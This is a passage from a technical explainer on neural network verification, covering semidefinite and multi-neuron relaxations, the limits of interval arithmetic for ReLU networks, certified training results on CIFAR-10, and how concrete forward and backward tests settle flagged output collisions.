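A multi-neuron relaxation adds constraints that link the outputs of several neurons. For the two-input network, one such constraint is a₁ + a₂ ≤ 1 + x₁. It holds because the left side is 2x₁, x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂ or 0, depending on the sign pattern, and none of these exceeds 1 + x₁ on the square. Since x₁ ≤ 1, the output is at most 2.

The two triangles together allow a₁ + a₂ to be as large as 2 + x₁, so the joint constraint removes one unit of excess. The analysis can derive this constraint only because it uses the relation between z₁ and z₂. With only the separate ranges [−2, 2], the corner (z₁, z₂) = (2, 2) would be possible, and no joint constraint could bring the sum below 4 there.

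The number of combinations limits this approach. A group of k unstable neurons can have up to 2ᵏ sign patterns, and the constraints have to cover every pattern that occurs. Even with groups of two, a layer of 1,024 neurons has 523,776 possible pairs. Verifiers therefore use small groups and only some of them, so they can miss the pair responsible for a spurious collision. They can instead branch on the sign of a neuron, which removes its relaxation error but doubles the number of cases.

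### Semidefinite relaxations

Semidefinite relaxations link all the neurons at once through the products of their values. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, rewrite a = ReLU(z) as three conditions: a ≥ 0, a ≥ z and a(a − z) = 0. The last condition forces a to equal either 0 or z, but its products make the problem hard. The paper therefore replaces each product of two variables with a new variable and collects the new variables in a matrix. In a real run of the network, this matrix is the outer product of a vector with itself. The relaxation requires only that the matrix be positive semidefinite, which means that its entries are the dot products of some set of vectors.

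We can solve the two-input network by hand by replacing each variable with an arrow. The variable's value is the arrow's component along a fixed unit arrow e, and the product of two variables becomes the dot product of their arrows.

1. Each input satisfies x² ≤ 1, so the arrows for x₁ and x₂ have length at most 1.
2. The condition a · a = a · z puts the tip of a on a sphere whose diameter is z. The largest component of a along e is then half of the component of z along e plus half of the length of z.
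3. Adding this up for both neurons bounds the output by the component of x₁ along e, which is at most 1, plus half of the combined lengths of z₁ and z₂.
4. The squared lengths of z₁ and z₂ add up to twice those of x₁ and x₂, hence to at most 4. Their combined length is therefore at most 2√2.
5. The bound on the output is 1 + √2, or about 2.41.

This rules out outputs of 2.5 or more, which the triangle relaxation could not do. Raghunathan and colleagues use the same two neurons to show the advantage of reasoning about neurons jointly. For a single neuron, the triangle is at least as tight, so the gain comes entirely from combining neurons. They prove that for networks with random weights, the gap between the two relaxations grows with the square root of the dimension.

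The bound of 2.41 is still above the true maximum of 2. *(DNN)²* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) studies a tighter version, the doubly non-negative relaxation. It splits each z into a positive part, a, and a negative part, b = a − z. Both parts are non-negative, as are the distances from an input to the ends of its interval, such as 1 + x₂. The product of any two of these quantities is therefore non-negative, and the relaxation requires the matrix entry for each product to be non-negative too. In the arrow solution that reaches 2.41, the dot product standing for b₁(1 + x₂) is about −0.29. The doubly non-negative relaxation excludes this solution, so its bound is below 2.41.

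Three versions of the problem differ only in the matrices they allow. The completely positive version requires the matrix to be the Gram matrix of vectors with no negative coordinates. It gives the exact answer but is NP-hard to solve. The doubly non-negative version allows more matrices, and the ordinary semidefinite version allows more still.

The main obstacle to all of them is the computing time and memory they need. The number of variables grows with the square of the number of neurons, and the time for each step of a standard solver grows with the cube. Chiu and colleagues put the practical limit of semidefinite methods at about 10,000 neurons, compared with millions for bound propagation methods such as CROWN. The doubly non-negative version is even harder to solve. Zhang and colleagues' standard solver ran out of memory on a test network with 11 hidden layers of 11 neurons.

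To reduce the computation, Zhang and colleagues write the matrix as the product of a two-column table and its transpose, then search for that table. The solution time grows far more slowly, but the search can stop at a solution that is only locally best. Its value may be smaller than the true maximum, so using it as an upper bound could miss a real collision. A separate calculation must therefore certify that the solution is the best one overall.

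Zhang and colleagues' bounds matched the exact answer in 95% of cases on random networks with two inputs and ten hidden neurons. The doubly non-negative relaxation itself was exact in all but two of their tests, and they never certified a solution that was only locally optimal. These networks were all small and untrained, and they leave open whether the relaxation stays exact on larger, trained ones. Their certification step also requires solving a semidefinite problem as large as the original, so the complete method does not yet scale.

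Another approach builds part of the semidefinite relaxation into bound propagation. It is designed for a ball of inputs, which contains every picture within a given Euclidean distance of the original. A box approximates this ball poorly. For 784 pixels, the corners of the surrounding box are 28 times as far from the centre as the ball's surface is. The 2025 method SDP-CROWN encloses each layer's values in the intersection of a box and an ellipsoid. The ellipsoid's axes must be parallel to the coordinate axes, so it fits badly when a layer squeezes the ball in a direction that isn't parallel to any of them.

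Chiu and colleagues' 2026 method keeps the slanted shape and adjusts the linear bounds to it. On five image classifiers, it improved verified accuracy over earlier methods by 17% to 57.5%. SDP-CROWN already works well on networks trained with a limit on how strongly the output reacts to the input, so Chiu and colleagues chose networks trained without that limit, where the older enclosure is weakest.

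### When an analysis loses nothing

Abstract interpretation has a precise condition for the absence of loss. Let A(X) be the smallest shape in the abstract domain that contains the set X, so for intervals it is the tightest box. For a function f and an input set P, Bruni, Giacobazzi and colleagues (2021), in *A Logic for Locally Complete Abstract Interpretations*, call the domain *locally complete* if

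A(f(P)) = A(f(A(P))).

The left side applies f to the real set P and then takes the enclosing shape. The right side encloses P first, as an analysis does. If the two sides are equal, enclosing P first does not make the final shape any larger. The domain is *complete* for f if the equality holds for every P.

In the difference network on [0, 1], the hidden pairs (2x, x) form a segment. Replacing this segment with its bounding box widens the result of subtraction from [0, 1] to [−1, 2], so intervals are not locally complete for subtraction on the segment. They are locally complete for addition, which gives [0, 3] on both the segment and the box. Zonotopes can represent the segment exactly, so for them A(P) = P and subtraction loses no precision.

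The two-input network's hidden outputs form the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). The box around it adds the corner (2, 2), which gives the false bound of 4. A zonotope is always symmetric about its centre, so it can't fit a triangle exactly. General polyhedra can represent the triangle exactly because they allow the constraint a₁ + a₂ ≤ 2, which defines its slanted side.

If every step of an analysis is locally complete on the set that actually reaches it, and uses the tightest rule for that step, the final result is A(E), the smallest shape around the exact image E. Suppose also that the allowed outputs form a shape in the domain. If all of E is allowed, the smallest shape around E also fits inside the allowed set, and the analysis raises no alarm. Any alarm therefore means that some input gives a forbidden output.

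No interval can express the requirement that an output be non-zero. If the possible outputs are −1 and 1, the tightest interval containing them also contains 0, so it can't prove the requirement even though both outputs satisfy it. A single proof doesn't require completeness, because even a loose computed set can avoid overlapping the forbidden set.

An analysis is rarely complete on every input set. Bruni and colleagues give the absolute value function as an example. For the inputs −7 and 7, the function returns only 7, but interval analysis replaces these inputs with the interval [−7, 7] and returns [0, 7]. If outputs must be positive, the analysis raises a false alarm at 0. When all inputs have the same sign, the analysis is locally complete and doesn't raise this false alarm.

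Their logic confirms local completeness by pairing the over-approximation with a set Q of outputs that the program really produces. If A(Q) contains every possible output, then checking Q is enough to decide any requirement that the domain can express, because Q contains a forbidden output if the program can produce one. For the difference network on [0, 1], the inputs 0 and 1 give Q = {0, 1}, and the symbolic interval [0, 1] confirms that no output lies outside A(Q). In general, if an analyst finds inputs that reach both ends of a computed interval, the interval is as tight as possible.

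A failed attempt at such a proof can also show where the domain is too coarse. *Model Checking as Program Verification by Abstract Interpretation* (Baldan, Bruni and colleagues, 2025) checks a model of cars at a traffic light for the property that whenever the light is green, the car is driving at the next step. The property holds, but the first domain raises a false alarm because its closest description of the two green states also includes other states. The proof fails at the point where the domain approximates those two states. Adding a description of those two states alone, along with its overlaps with existing descriptions, removes the alarm.

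*Elusive but Coverable* (Carpenter and Giacobazzi, 2026) proves that, for every non-trivial abstract domain and input set, no general procedure can list all the programs for which an analysis is locally complete. It also shows that a computer can list a smaller collection that contains, for each function computed by a locally complete program, at least one program that computes it. For a feed-forward ReLU network on a box, local completeness is decidable because exact bounds are computable in principle. However, checking it by computing those bounds takes as much work as settling the collision exactly.

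## Whether a network can be built to avoid false collisions

Better abstract domains reduce false collisions by changing the analysis. Another approach is to keep interval arithmetic, which is fast, and change the network. This works for the difference network, because the single neuron ReLU(x) computes the same function and has exact interval images. More generally, a suitable network exists whenever the designer fixes a margin of error in advance. But if the proof must hold right up to the boundary between two classes, no ReLU network is good enough, even for three points on a line.

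### The three-point theorem

*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) studies a network f with one input and one output, where the sign of the output gives the label, 1 or −1. The points −2, 0 and 2 have the labels −1, 1 and −1. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so intervals of radius ε around the three points don't overlap for any ε below 1.

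A network is *completely provable* for these points if interval arithmetic proves the right sign on all three intervals for every ε below 1. The theorem is that no feed-forward ReLU network of any size or layout is completely provable. The proof assumes that such a network exists and derives a contradiction:

1. The output must be positive everywhere between −1 and 1, and negative between −3 and −1 and between 1 and 3.
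2. A ReLU network is continuous, so its output must pass through zero at the midpoints. Hence f(−1) = f(1) = 0, which is a real collision between two inputs.
3. A more general theorem in the same paper covers any ReLU network that gives the same output y at two or more inputs. Some box strictly inside the smallest box around those inputs has an interval image that contains y. Here the box is an interval [a, b] with −1 < a ≤ b < 1, and its interval image contains 0.
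4. Let ε be the larger of |a| and |b|, which is below 1. The interval [−ε, ε] contains [a, b], and interval arithmetic never gives a smaller result for a larger input, so the interval image of [−ε, ε] also contains 0.
5. By step 1, the true output is positive on all of [−ε, ε]. The collision with the forbidden set, zero and below, is therefore spurious, and the proof fails at radius ε.

The network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals 1 − |x|, shows the effect. It has the right sign on [−r, r] for every radius r below 1. On [−0.6, 0.6], its exact image is [0.4, 1]. Interval analysis bounds each neuron by [0, 0.6], so it computes the image as [−0.2, 1] and raises a false alarm. It does the same at every radius from 0.5 up to 1.

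### Why a real collision forces a false one

Two different inputs that give the same output must merge at some step of the calculation. Copying a number or multiplying it by a non-zero constant never merges two different values. In a ReLU network, two values merge when an addition gives two different pairs the same sum, or when a ReLU turns two negative numbers into 0. In both cases their midpoint merges with them, because the midpoint of two pairs with the sum s also has the sum s, and the midpoint of two negative numbers is negative.

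In the example, the hidden pair (ReLU(x), ReLU(−x)) is (0, 1) at x = −1 and (1, 0) at x = 1. Their midpoint (½, ½) also gives the output 0. No input produces this midpoint, because one of the two neurons is always 0. But on [−½, ½], interval arithmetic encloses the hidden pairs in the square [0, ½] × [0, ½], which has (½, ½) as a corner.

The general proof uses the same idea. As the input interval grows towards [−1, 1], the hidden box grows continuously towards one that contains both hidden points and everything between them, so it contains the midpoint before the input interval reaches full length. If the two hidden points agree in some coordinate, the inputs merged there at an earlier step, and the argument applies to that step first.

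Mirman and colleagues open their paper with a drawing of this loss. It follows the intervals [−3, −1], [−1, 1] and [1, 3] through a robust network. Rectangles show the interval bounds, and dashed lines show the network's true values. After the second affine step, two rectangles overlap although the true values do not. At the output, all three interval images are [−1, 1], so the bounds no longer separate the regions.

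The midpoint argument fails for an activation that falls and then rises. The absolute value function maps both −1 and 1 to 1, but their midpoint to 0. A network with the single neuron |x| and output 1 − |x| has the exact interval image [1 − ε, 1] on [−ε, ε], and the network is completely provable for the three points. The theorem therefore applies to ReLU networks and, as the paper notes, extends to bounded activations that never decrease, but not to activations such as the absolute value. In preliminary experiments that the paper mentions, replacing ReLU with such functions did not make networks easier to train or to prove robust.

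### How much depends on "completely"

The theorem guarantees a false alarm at some radius below 1, but not at any particular one. The following networks, with t between 0 and 1, can delay it as long as the designer likes:

f(x) = 1 − [ReLU(x − t) + ReLU(−x − t)] / (1 − t)

For t = 0, this is the earlier example. For larger t, the output stays at 1 from −t to t, then falls steeply to zero at −1 and 1. Around the points −2 and 2, interval arithmetic proves the right sign for every radius below 1. Around 0, it fails only at radii of (1 + t)/2 or more, so false alarms begin at radius 0.95 for t = 0.9 and 0.995 for t = 0.99. The drawback is a steeper slope near the boundary, 10 for t = 0.9 and 100 for t = 0.99.

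For every radius below 1, some network is provable at that radius, but no single network is provable at all of them. Mirman and colleagues use their theorem to explain why few proofs succeed in practice, but the explanation is weak because image benchmarks fix one radius in advance. Under the theorem, all the false alarms could lie in a thin band next to the midpoint, beyond the radius that a benchmark tests.

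### Interval universal approximation

The classical universal approximation theorem states that neural networks can approximate any continuous function arbitrarily closely. Baader and colleagues, who gave the example of two equivalent networks with different interval images, prove a version for interval analysis. For any continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and any error δ > 0, there is a ReLU network such that, for every box of inputs, the ends of its interval image are within δ of the function's true minimum and maximum on that box.

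The construction has three steps:

1. Divide the range of the function into horizontal slices of height δ/2.
2. For each slice, build a small network that outputs 1 where the function is clearly above the slice and 0 where it is clearly below. This network adds up small bumps placed on a fine grid of inputs and cuts off everything above 1.
3. Multiply the slice networks by δ/2, add them, and add the function's minimum.

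The cut-off stops the errors from accumulating because it keeps the interval for the slice within [0, 1], however loose the interval for the sum of the bumps is. Slices well above or below the function's values on the box have exact intervals. Only two slices at each end of the function's range on the box can add an error, and each adds at most δ/2.

For example, the paper approximates 3x − x³ on [−2, 2] with five slices, which corresponds to δ = 1.6. On [−1, 1], the function ranges over [−2, 2], and the network's interval image is [−2, 1.2]. This interval contains every output of the network but misses the function's values above 1.2, because the network only approximates the function.

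The universal approximation theorem is compatible with the three-point theorem because the designer chooses δ first and then builds a network for it. A completely provable network would have to work for every margin, however small, because the true output shrinks to zero as the interval approaches the midpoint. The approximation theorem does not guarantee the sign once the margin is smaller than δ. But if two regions have true images more than 2δ apart, it provides a network whose interval images for them are disjoint.

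*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extends the result to most activations in use, including the sigmoid and tanh. The only requirement is that the activation can be used to build a function that never decreases and levels off on both sides. ReLU meets this requirement because ReLU(1 − ReLU(−x)) rises from 0 to 1 and stays there.

They also show why the theorem is of little use for building networks. Their construction, like the earlier one, grows exponentially with the number of inputs. For a picture of 784 pixels, dividing each pixel's range into ten would give a grid of 10⁷⁸⁴ cells. A fast alternative is unlikely to exist. If a fast method could turn any network into one with nearly exact interval images, a single interval calculation on the new network would closely approximate the original network's range of outputs. For outputs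 between 0 and 1, approximating this range is trivial if an error of ½ or more is allowed, but they prove that for any fixed smaller error it is harder than the NP-complete problems, under a standard assumption of complexity theory.

A tighter analysis makes more networks suitable but doesn't remove the limit. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) examines which piecewise linear functions can be computed by a ReLU network that a given relaxation can analyze without losing precision. For functions of one input, relaxations tighter than intervals allow more functions, and sometimes exponentially more networks for the same function. For several inputs, some convex, non-decreasing functions have no network that even the tightest single-neuron relaxation can analyze exactly.

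### The limit for one hidden layer

Mirman and colleagues prove a limit for networks with one hidden layer. Their test points are 2, 4, 6 and so on, with labels that alternate −1, 1, −1. The network must output each point's label exactly, and interval arithmetic must be enough to prove that the output keeps the right sign within a fixed radius α of each point. No network with one hidden layer can do this for ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.

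For α = ¼, the limit is 8 + 5 = 13 points, from 2 to 26. The intervals around them are 0.5 wide, with gaps of 1.5 between them. The paper still builds a one-hidden-layer network that is robust up to the midpoints, using one tent-shaped bump for each point, but interval arithmetic can't prove that the network is robust.

The difficulty comes from the repeated changes of direction. To move between 1 and −1 over a distance of 2, the output must have a slope of magnitude at least 1, so the slope must change by at least 2 at each turn. With one hidden layer, the slope changes only where a neuron switches on or off. A neuron that switches on as x increases stays on at all later points and adds the magnitude of its slope to the interval radius at each one. A neuron that switches off as x increases does the same at earlier points. With enough turns, the interval at one end of the row becomes too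 wide.

This argument needs the outputs to stay at 1 and −1. If only the signs matter, one hidden layer is enough for any number of points at α = ¼. The network has one neuron at each of the positions 1, 3, 5 and so on, starts from f(1) = 1.5, and has weights chosen so that the slopes around 2, 4 and 6 are −3, 9 and −27, each −3 times the one before. The outputs at 2, 4 and 6 are then −1.5, 4.5 and −13.5, while the interval radii are 0.75, 3.75 and 12.75. The radius stays smaller than the size of the output at every later point, so interval arithmetic proves every sign. But the outputs triple in size from each point to the next, which makes the network impractical for long rows. With a second hidden layer, interval universal approximation applies and outputs of normal size are possible.

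### Certified training

Certified training looks for a provable network by gradient descent instead of constructing one. In its basic form, interval bound propagation (IBP), each training step computes interval bounds for the region around a training picture. From these, it takes a lower bound mᵢ on the correct class's score minus the score of each other class i. The loss is

log(1 + Σ exp(−mᵢ)),

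which is small only if every mᵢ is well above zero. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights to lower this loss.

The loss rewards narrow intervals as well as correct answers, so training favours small weights and routes that do not cancel each other. For the difference network, it would favour the equivalent single neuron. Training also leaves fewer neurons unstable and switches neurons off, which removes their contribution.

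These changes restrict what the network can compute, so it classifies fewer pictures correctly. The loss also counts spurious collisions as if they were real, which pushes the weights further than robustness requires. Newer methods reduce this pressure by combining intervals with attacks, which search the region for an input that the network gets wrong. An attack gives a lower bound on the worst loss in the region, and intervals give an upper bound:

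- *SABR* runs an attack and then computes intervals only for a small box around the input it found.
- *TAPS* uses intervals for the first part of the network and attacks for the rest.
- *MTL-IBP* takes a weighted average of the attack loss and the interval loss.
- *AD-CERT* replaces the attack loss with a comparison to a teacher, a network already trained against attacks. On attacked pictures, the new network must match the class probabilities that the teacher gives for the originals.

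None of these mixed losses is a sound bound, but this doesn't weaken the final proof, because a separate verifier checks the finished network. Networks usually do worse when trained with tighter relaxations than when trained with intervals. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) cites work that attributes this to jumps and high sensitivity in the resulting loss, which make it hard to minimise.

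### Clean, attacked and certified accuracy

*CTBENCH* compares training methods using one code base, one network design and systematic tuning, and measures three accuracies. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered pictures that the network classifies correctly. Attacked accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after a strong attack. Certified accuracy is the share for which a complete verifier proves, within 1,000 seconds per picture, that the network stays correct under every change within the radius.

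The table gives percentages for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, when each colour value may change by up to 2/255. The last column is the difference between attacked and certified accuracy, in percentage points. The first four rows come from Mao and colleagues. The last two come from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026), which used the same code base and network design but a different verifier.

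| Training method | Clean | Attacked | Certified | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks only (PGD) | 88.67 | 72.41 | about 0 | about 72 |
| Intervals only (IBP) | 67.49 | 56.10 | 55.99 | 0.11 |
| SABR | 77.86 | 65.56 | 63.61 | 1.95 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 67.69 | 64.41 | 3.28 |
| AD-CERT | 79.21 | 68.38 | 65.20 | 3.18 |
| CC-DIST | 81.04 | 69.97 | 59.80 | 10.17 |

With ordinary training, the same design reaches a clean accuracy of 91.27%. Interval training lowers this by almost 24 points, and the mixed methods lower it by about 10 to 13. CC-DIST also learns from a teacher, but it copies the teacher's internal features instead of its class probabilities. Its original publication reported a higher certified accuracy, 64.60%, and Melis and colleagues accept that more tuning might narrow the difference.

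The weight on the interval loss controls the trade-off. When Melis and colleagues gradually lowered it on Tiny ImageNet, a larger set of photographs, accuracy rose on both clean and attacked images. Certified accuracy also rose at first, but then collapsed. Some interval training is therefore necessary, but too much lowers even certified accuracy.

Mao and colleagues estimated tightness, the true radius divided by the interval radius, and found that it was close to 0 for the networks with the most proofs at small radii. The interval images of these networks are therefore loose, and interval arithmetic alone would still raise many false alarms. The proofs come from a stronger verifier, which uses slanted bounds and splits the problem into cases. Training has made the networks simple enough for this verifier to finish in time.

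At the larger radius of 8/255, the accuracy losses are larger and the methods differ less. Plain interval training certifies 35.28% of the images, and no ReLU network in either comparison reaches 36%. AD-CERT's network has a clean accuracy almost 20 points below its teacher's. SortNet, which replaces ReLU with a design that limits how fast the output can change, certifies 40.39%, so part of the limit comes from the type of network.

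All these figures are probably somewhat too high. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* reports that researchers in this field, including those behind *CTBENCH*, commonly tune their settings on the test images. Every method the paper tried did worse when tuned on separate images. The paper also found that better tuning alone improved the older methods considerably, and that progress at the larger radius has been marginal since interval training began.

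### The gap between attacked and certified accuracy

The gap between attacked and certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that remain undecided. For each of these, either the verifier failed to rule out a spurious collision or the attack failed to find a real one. The true share of pictures on which the network is robust lies between the certified and attacked accuracies, which are 64.41% and 67.69% for MTL-IBP in the table.

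The gap depends on the attack and the verifier as well as on the network. A stronger attack lowers attacked accuracy by finding more real collisions, and a stronger verifier raises certified accuracy by ruling out more spurious ones. For the network trained only against attacks, the gap of about 72 points mainly reflects the verifier's time limit. Its certified accuracy of "about 0" is based on the first ten pictures, none of which the verifier could certify in 1,000 seconds each, so it is unknown how many of the collisions are spurious.

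Giving the verifier more time may not help much on networks that already suit it. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, reducing the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image left the best trade-offs on CIFAR-10 unchanged. For MTL-IBP at the smaller radius, the shorter limit cut total verification time from 1,311 hours to 208.

A small gap doesn't mean a network is robust. Interval training leaves only 0.11% of the pictures undecided, but the network misclassifies 32.51% of the originals, and attacks succeed on another 11.39%. The network trained only against attacks withstands them on 72.41% of the pictures, although almost none of these are proved robust. Training on intervals alone thus removes nearly all the undecided cases but leaves many more real errors than training against attacks.

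## Testing a flagged collision with concrete points

An analyst can try to settle an undecided collision by testing individual points. A *forward test* runs the network on one allowed input and checks whether the output is forbidden. A *backward test* starts from one output and checks whether any allowed input produces it.

### What each test proves

A forward test takes one run of the network. For a fully connected network, that means about one multiplication per weight, or about 13,000 for an ACAS Xu network. If the output is forbidden, the collision is real, and the input is a witness that anyone with a copy of the network can check by repeating the run.

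If the output is allowed, the test rules out only that input as a witness. Even a million failed attempts don't prove the collision spurious, because an untested input might be one. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification by Abstract Interpretation* (Tsao, 2024) describes attacks as complete but unsound. "Complete" means that an attack never raises a false alarm, since a network that meets its requirement has no bad input to find, and "unsound" means that an attack can miss a bad input.

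A backward test that finds an allowed input for a forbidden output also yields a witness. If no allowed input produces that output, the analyst can remove only that point from the computed set. For the difference network on [0, 1], showing that 1.7 is unreachable doesn't rule out a collision with outputs of 1.5 or more, because 1.6 or 1.8 might still be reachable. A forbidden interval contains infinitely many points, so a refutation needs an argument that covers all of them at once.

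### Why the backward test is hard

The linear steps of a network are easy to reverse, but ReLU is not, because although a positive output equals its input, an output of 0 could come from 0 or any negative number. If the analyst knows which neurons are on, the backward test becomes a linear program, a set of linear constraints that standard solvers handle quickly. With k unstable neurons, there can be 2ᵏ such programs.

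*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) proves that no method can avoid this growth in the worst case, under the usual assumption that NP-complete problems have no fast algorithm. Guy Katz and colleagues had claimed NP-completeness in 2017, but their proofs of membership in NP and of NP-hardness both had gaps.

One side is to show that a suitable hint makes a "yes" answer quick to check. Katz and colleagues used the input as the hint, without showing that it can be written in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use the on-off pattern of the neurons and check the rest with a linear program. Their revised version, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), derives two further results from this argument. If a witness exists, so does one whose length is polynomial in the size of the problem. If the number of ReLU neurons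 stays below a fixed limit, the backward test takes polynomial time, however many inputs the network has.

The other side is to show that the backward test is at least as hard as a known hard problem. Sälzer and Lange use 3SAT, which asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "X₁ or X₂ or not X₃". They turn a formula with n variables and m clauses into a network with one hidden layer:

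1. Each variable becomes an input x between 0 and 1, where 1 means true and 0 means false.
2. Each input feeds two neurons whose sum is ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) = |x − ½|. This sum is at most ½, and it equals ½ only at x = 0 and x = 1.
3. Each clause becomes one neuron. For the clause above, it computes ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − (1 − x₃)). When the inputs are all 0 or 1, it outputs 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false.
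4. The output y adds up the sums from step 2 and subtracts the clause neurons.
5. So y is at most n/2, and it reaches n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true.

The output n/2 is therefore reachable exactly when the formula has a solution. For example, the formula (X₀ or X₁ or X₂) and (not X₀ or X₁ or not X₂) and (not X₁ or X₂ or X₃) gives a network with 11 hidden neurons and the target output 2. The input (0, 1, 1, 0) produces 2, so it solves the formula. The input (0, 0, 0, 0) makes the first clause false and produces 1.

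Interval arithmetic gives this kind of network the image [−m, n] if the three variables in each clause are different. That interval contains n/2, so the analysis flags a collision for every formula, and deciding whether the collision is spurious means solving the formula. Each forward run tests one assignment, but 100 variables have about 10³⁰ assignments. Since y never exceeds n/2, the problem is just as hard if the forbidden set is [n/2, ∞) instead of the single point n/2.

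Step 2 corrects a mistake in the earlier proof by Katz and colleagues, which used a pair of neurons meant to accept only inputs close to 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange show that the pair also accepts every value in between. They also prove that the problem stays hard when all weights and biases come from a set of three numbers, one negative, one positive and zero. These are worst-case results, and verifiers settle many practical cases in seconds.

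### When two regions must reach the same point

A forward test of a collision between two regions runs the network on one input from each region. The pair confirms the collision only if the two outputs are equal in exact arithmetic. A backward test starts from a chosen output and confirms the collision only if each region contains an input that produces it.

The interval images of the difference network on A = [0, 1] and B = [1.5, 2] overlap on [1, 2]. Since f(x) = x on both regions, only the input x = y can produce the output y.

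| Output y in the overlap | Reachable from A | Reachable from B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes, from x = 1 | no |
| between 1 and 1.5 | no | no |
| from 1.5 to 2 | no | yes, from x = y |

No output is reachable from both regions, so the collision is spurious. This is a proof because the formula f(x) = x gives the result of the backward test for every y. Testing only the outputs 1, 1.1, 1.2 and so on up to 2 would not have ruled out a collision at the values in between.

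The network |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), by contrast, has a real collision between the regions [−1, −0.5] and [0.75, 2]. Their interval images are [0.5, 1] and [0.75, 2], which overlap on [0.75, 1]. The inputs −0.8 and 0.8 are a witness because both produce 0.8. This overlap is a quarter as wide as the spurious one, so the width of an overlap is a poor guide to whether a collision is real.

Random pairs almost never give exactly equal outputs, so a search has to reduce the difference between the two outputs. For a network with one output, it is enough to find one pair with a negative difference and one with a positive difference. In the |x| example, the pair (−0.5, 2) gives 0.5 − 2 = −1.5 and the pair (−1, 0.75) gives 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. As the inputs move gradually from the first pair to the second, they stay in their regions and the difference passes through zero, so four runs of the network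 prove that the collision is real. With several outputs, sign changes alone are not proof, because all the differences must reach zero at the same pair.

### Where candidate inputs come from

A forward test takes little compute, so most of the effort goes into choosing inputs. A failed proof often provides one. If a linear program maximises the network's output under the triangle relaxation, its solution includes an input that the analyst can run through the real network.

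For the two-input network on the square where both inputs run from −1 to 1, the relaxed maximum is 3. One solution that reaches it is the input (1, 0) with each neuron set to 1.5, but the network's real output for that input is 2. The input is therefore a witness to a real collision if outputs of 1.9 or more are forbidden, but not if the threshold is 2.5.

A candidate can also fail when a witness exists elsewhere. For the difference network on [−1, 1], the relaxed maximum is 1, and every x from 0 to 1 attains it. Suppose outputs of 0.9 or more are forbidden and the solver returns x = 0. The candidate fails because the real output there is 0, but x = 0.95 is a witness. Such failures are common because maximising the relaxed output tends to select inputs where the relaxation overestimates the real output most. At x = 0, the upper bound of the triangle relaxation for ReLU(2x) is 1, while the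 neuron's real value is 0.

Because of the dependency problem, an interval bound may not correspond to any single input. In an example from Tsao's slides, the inputs are x₁ in [1, 2] and x₂ in [2, 3], and the output is −ReLU(0.8x₁ − 0.7x₂) + 0.4 ReLU(0.6x₁ + 0.5x₂). The property to verify is that the output is at least 0.5, but interval analysis gives a lower bound of only 0.44. Reaching 0.44 would require the first neuron to be 0.2, which happens only at (2, 2), and the second to be 1.6, which happens only at (1, 2). The real outputs at these two points are 0.68 and 0.64. A zonotope gives a lower bound of 0.544, which proves that the interval alarm was false.

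Corners of the region are natural points to test because the bounds for a single neuron always occur there. In Tsao's example, the four corners give 0.64, 0.68, 0.84 and 1.08. The smallest is the true minimum because the only unstable neuron has a negative weight, which makes the output concave, and a concave function on a box is lowest at a corner. In other networks, all the witnesses can be in the interior. For example, the network |x| on [−1, 1] outputs 1 at both ends and 0 in the middle. A region with n inputs also has 2ⁿ corners, which is too many to test when the input is an image.

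Random sampling works well if witnesses are common. For the difference network on [0, 1] with outputs of 0.9 or more forbidden, a tenth of the inputs are witnesses, so 20 random inputs have about a 12% chance of including none. But if all ten coordinates of a witness must lie in the top tenth of their ranges, only one random point in ten billion is a witness.

Gradient search uses the slope of the network to find rare witnesses. The usual version, projected gradient descent (PGD), works as follows:

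1. Start from a random input in the region.
2. Compute the direction in which each input number should move to bring the output closer to the forbidden set.
3. Move each number a fixed step in that direction.
4. Move any number that has left its interval back to the nearest end, then repeat from step 2.

For the difference network on [−1, 1], with an output limit of 0.9 and a step of 0.25, a search from x = 0.1 moves to 0.35, 0.6 and 0.85. The next step would reach 1.1, which is outside the interval, so the search moves back to 1. The output there is 1, which exceeds the limit, so x = 1 is a witness. A search from x = −0.5 never moves, because the output is 0 for all negative inputs and so the slope is zero. Tools therefore restart the search from many points.

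A gradient search can miss a collision that exists. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results on SoundnessBench, a set of 60 problems that includes deliberately hidden counterexamples. SuperSimple, a minimal tool that runs PGD and then computes linear bounds, found none of them. The competition's winner, α,β-CROWN, which adds case-splitting to linear bounds, found 45. SuperSimple's gradient search therefore missed a real collision on at least 45 of the 60 problems.

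### Proving that a whole set of outputs is reachable

Two forward tests can prove that a range of outputs is reachable. If a continuous network has one output, and two inputs in a box give the outputs p and q, the network also produces every value between p and q, because its output changes without jumps along the straight line from one input to the other. The interval from p to q is therefore an inner approximation of the reachable outputs. For the difference network on [0, 1], running the inputs 0 and 1 proves that every output from 0 to 1 is reachable.

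Bounds on the network's slopes can give an inner approximation from a single run. Suppose a box has centre c and radius rᵢ for input i. Suppose also that the output's slope with respect to input i has the same sign everywhere in the box and a size between mᵢ and Mᵢ. Moving every input from the centre to the end that raises the output adds at least m₁r₁ + … + mₙrₙ, and moving every input to the other end subtracts at least as much. This gives two intervals:

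- inner approximation: N(c) ± (m₁r₁ + … + mₙrₙ)
- over-approximation: N(c) ± (M₁r₁ + … + Mₙrₙ)

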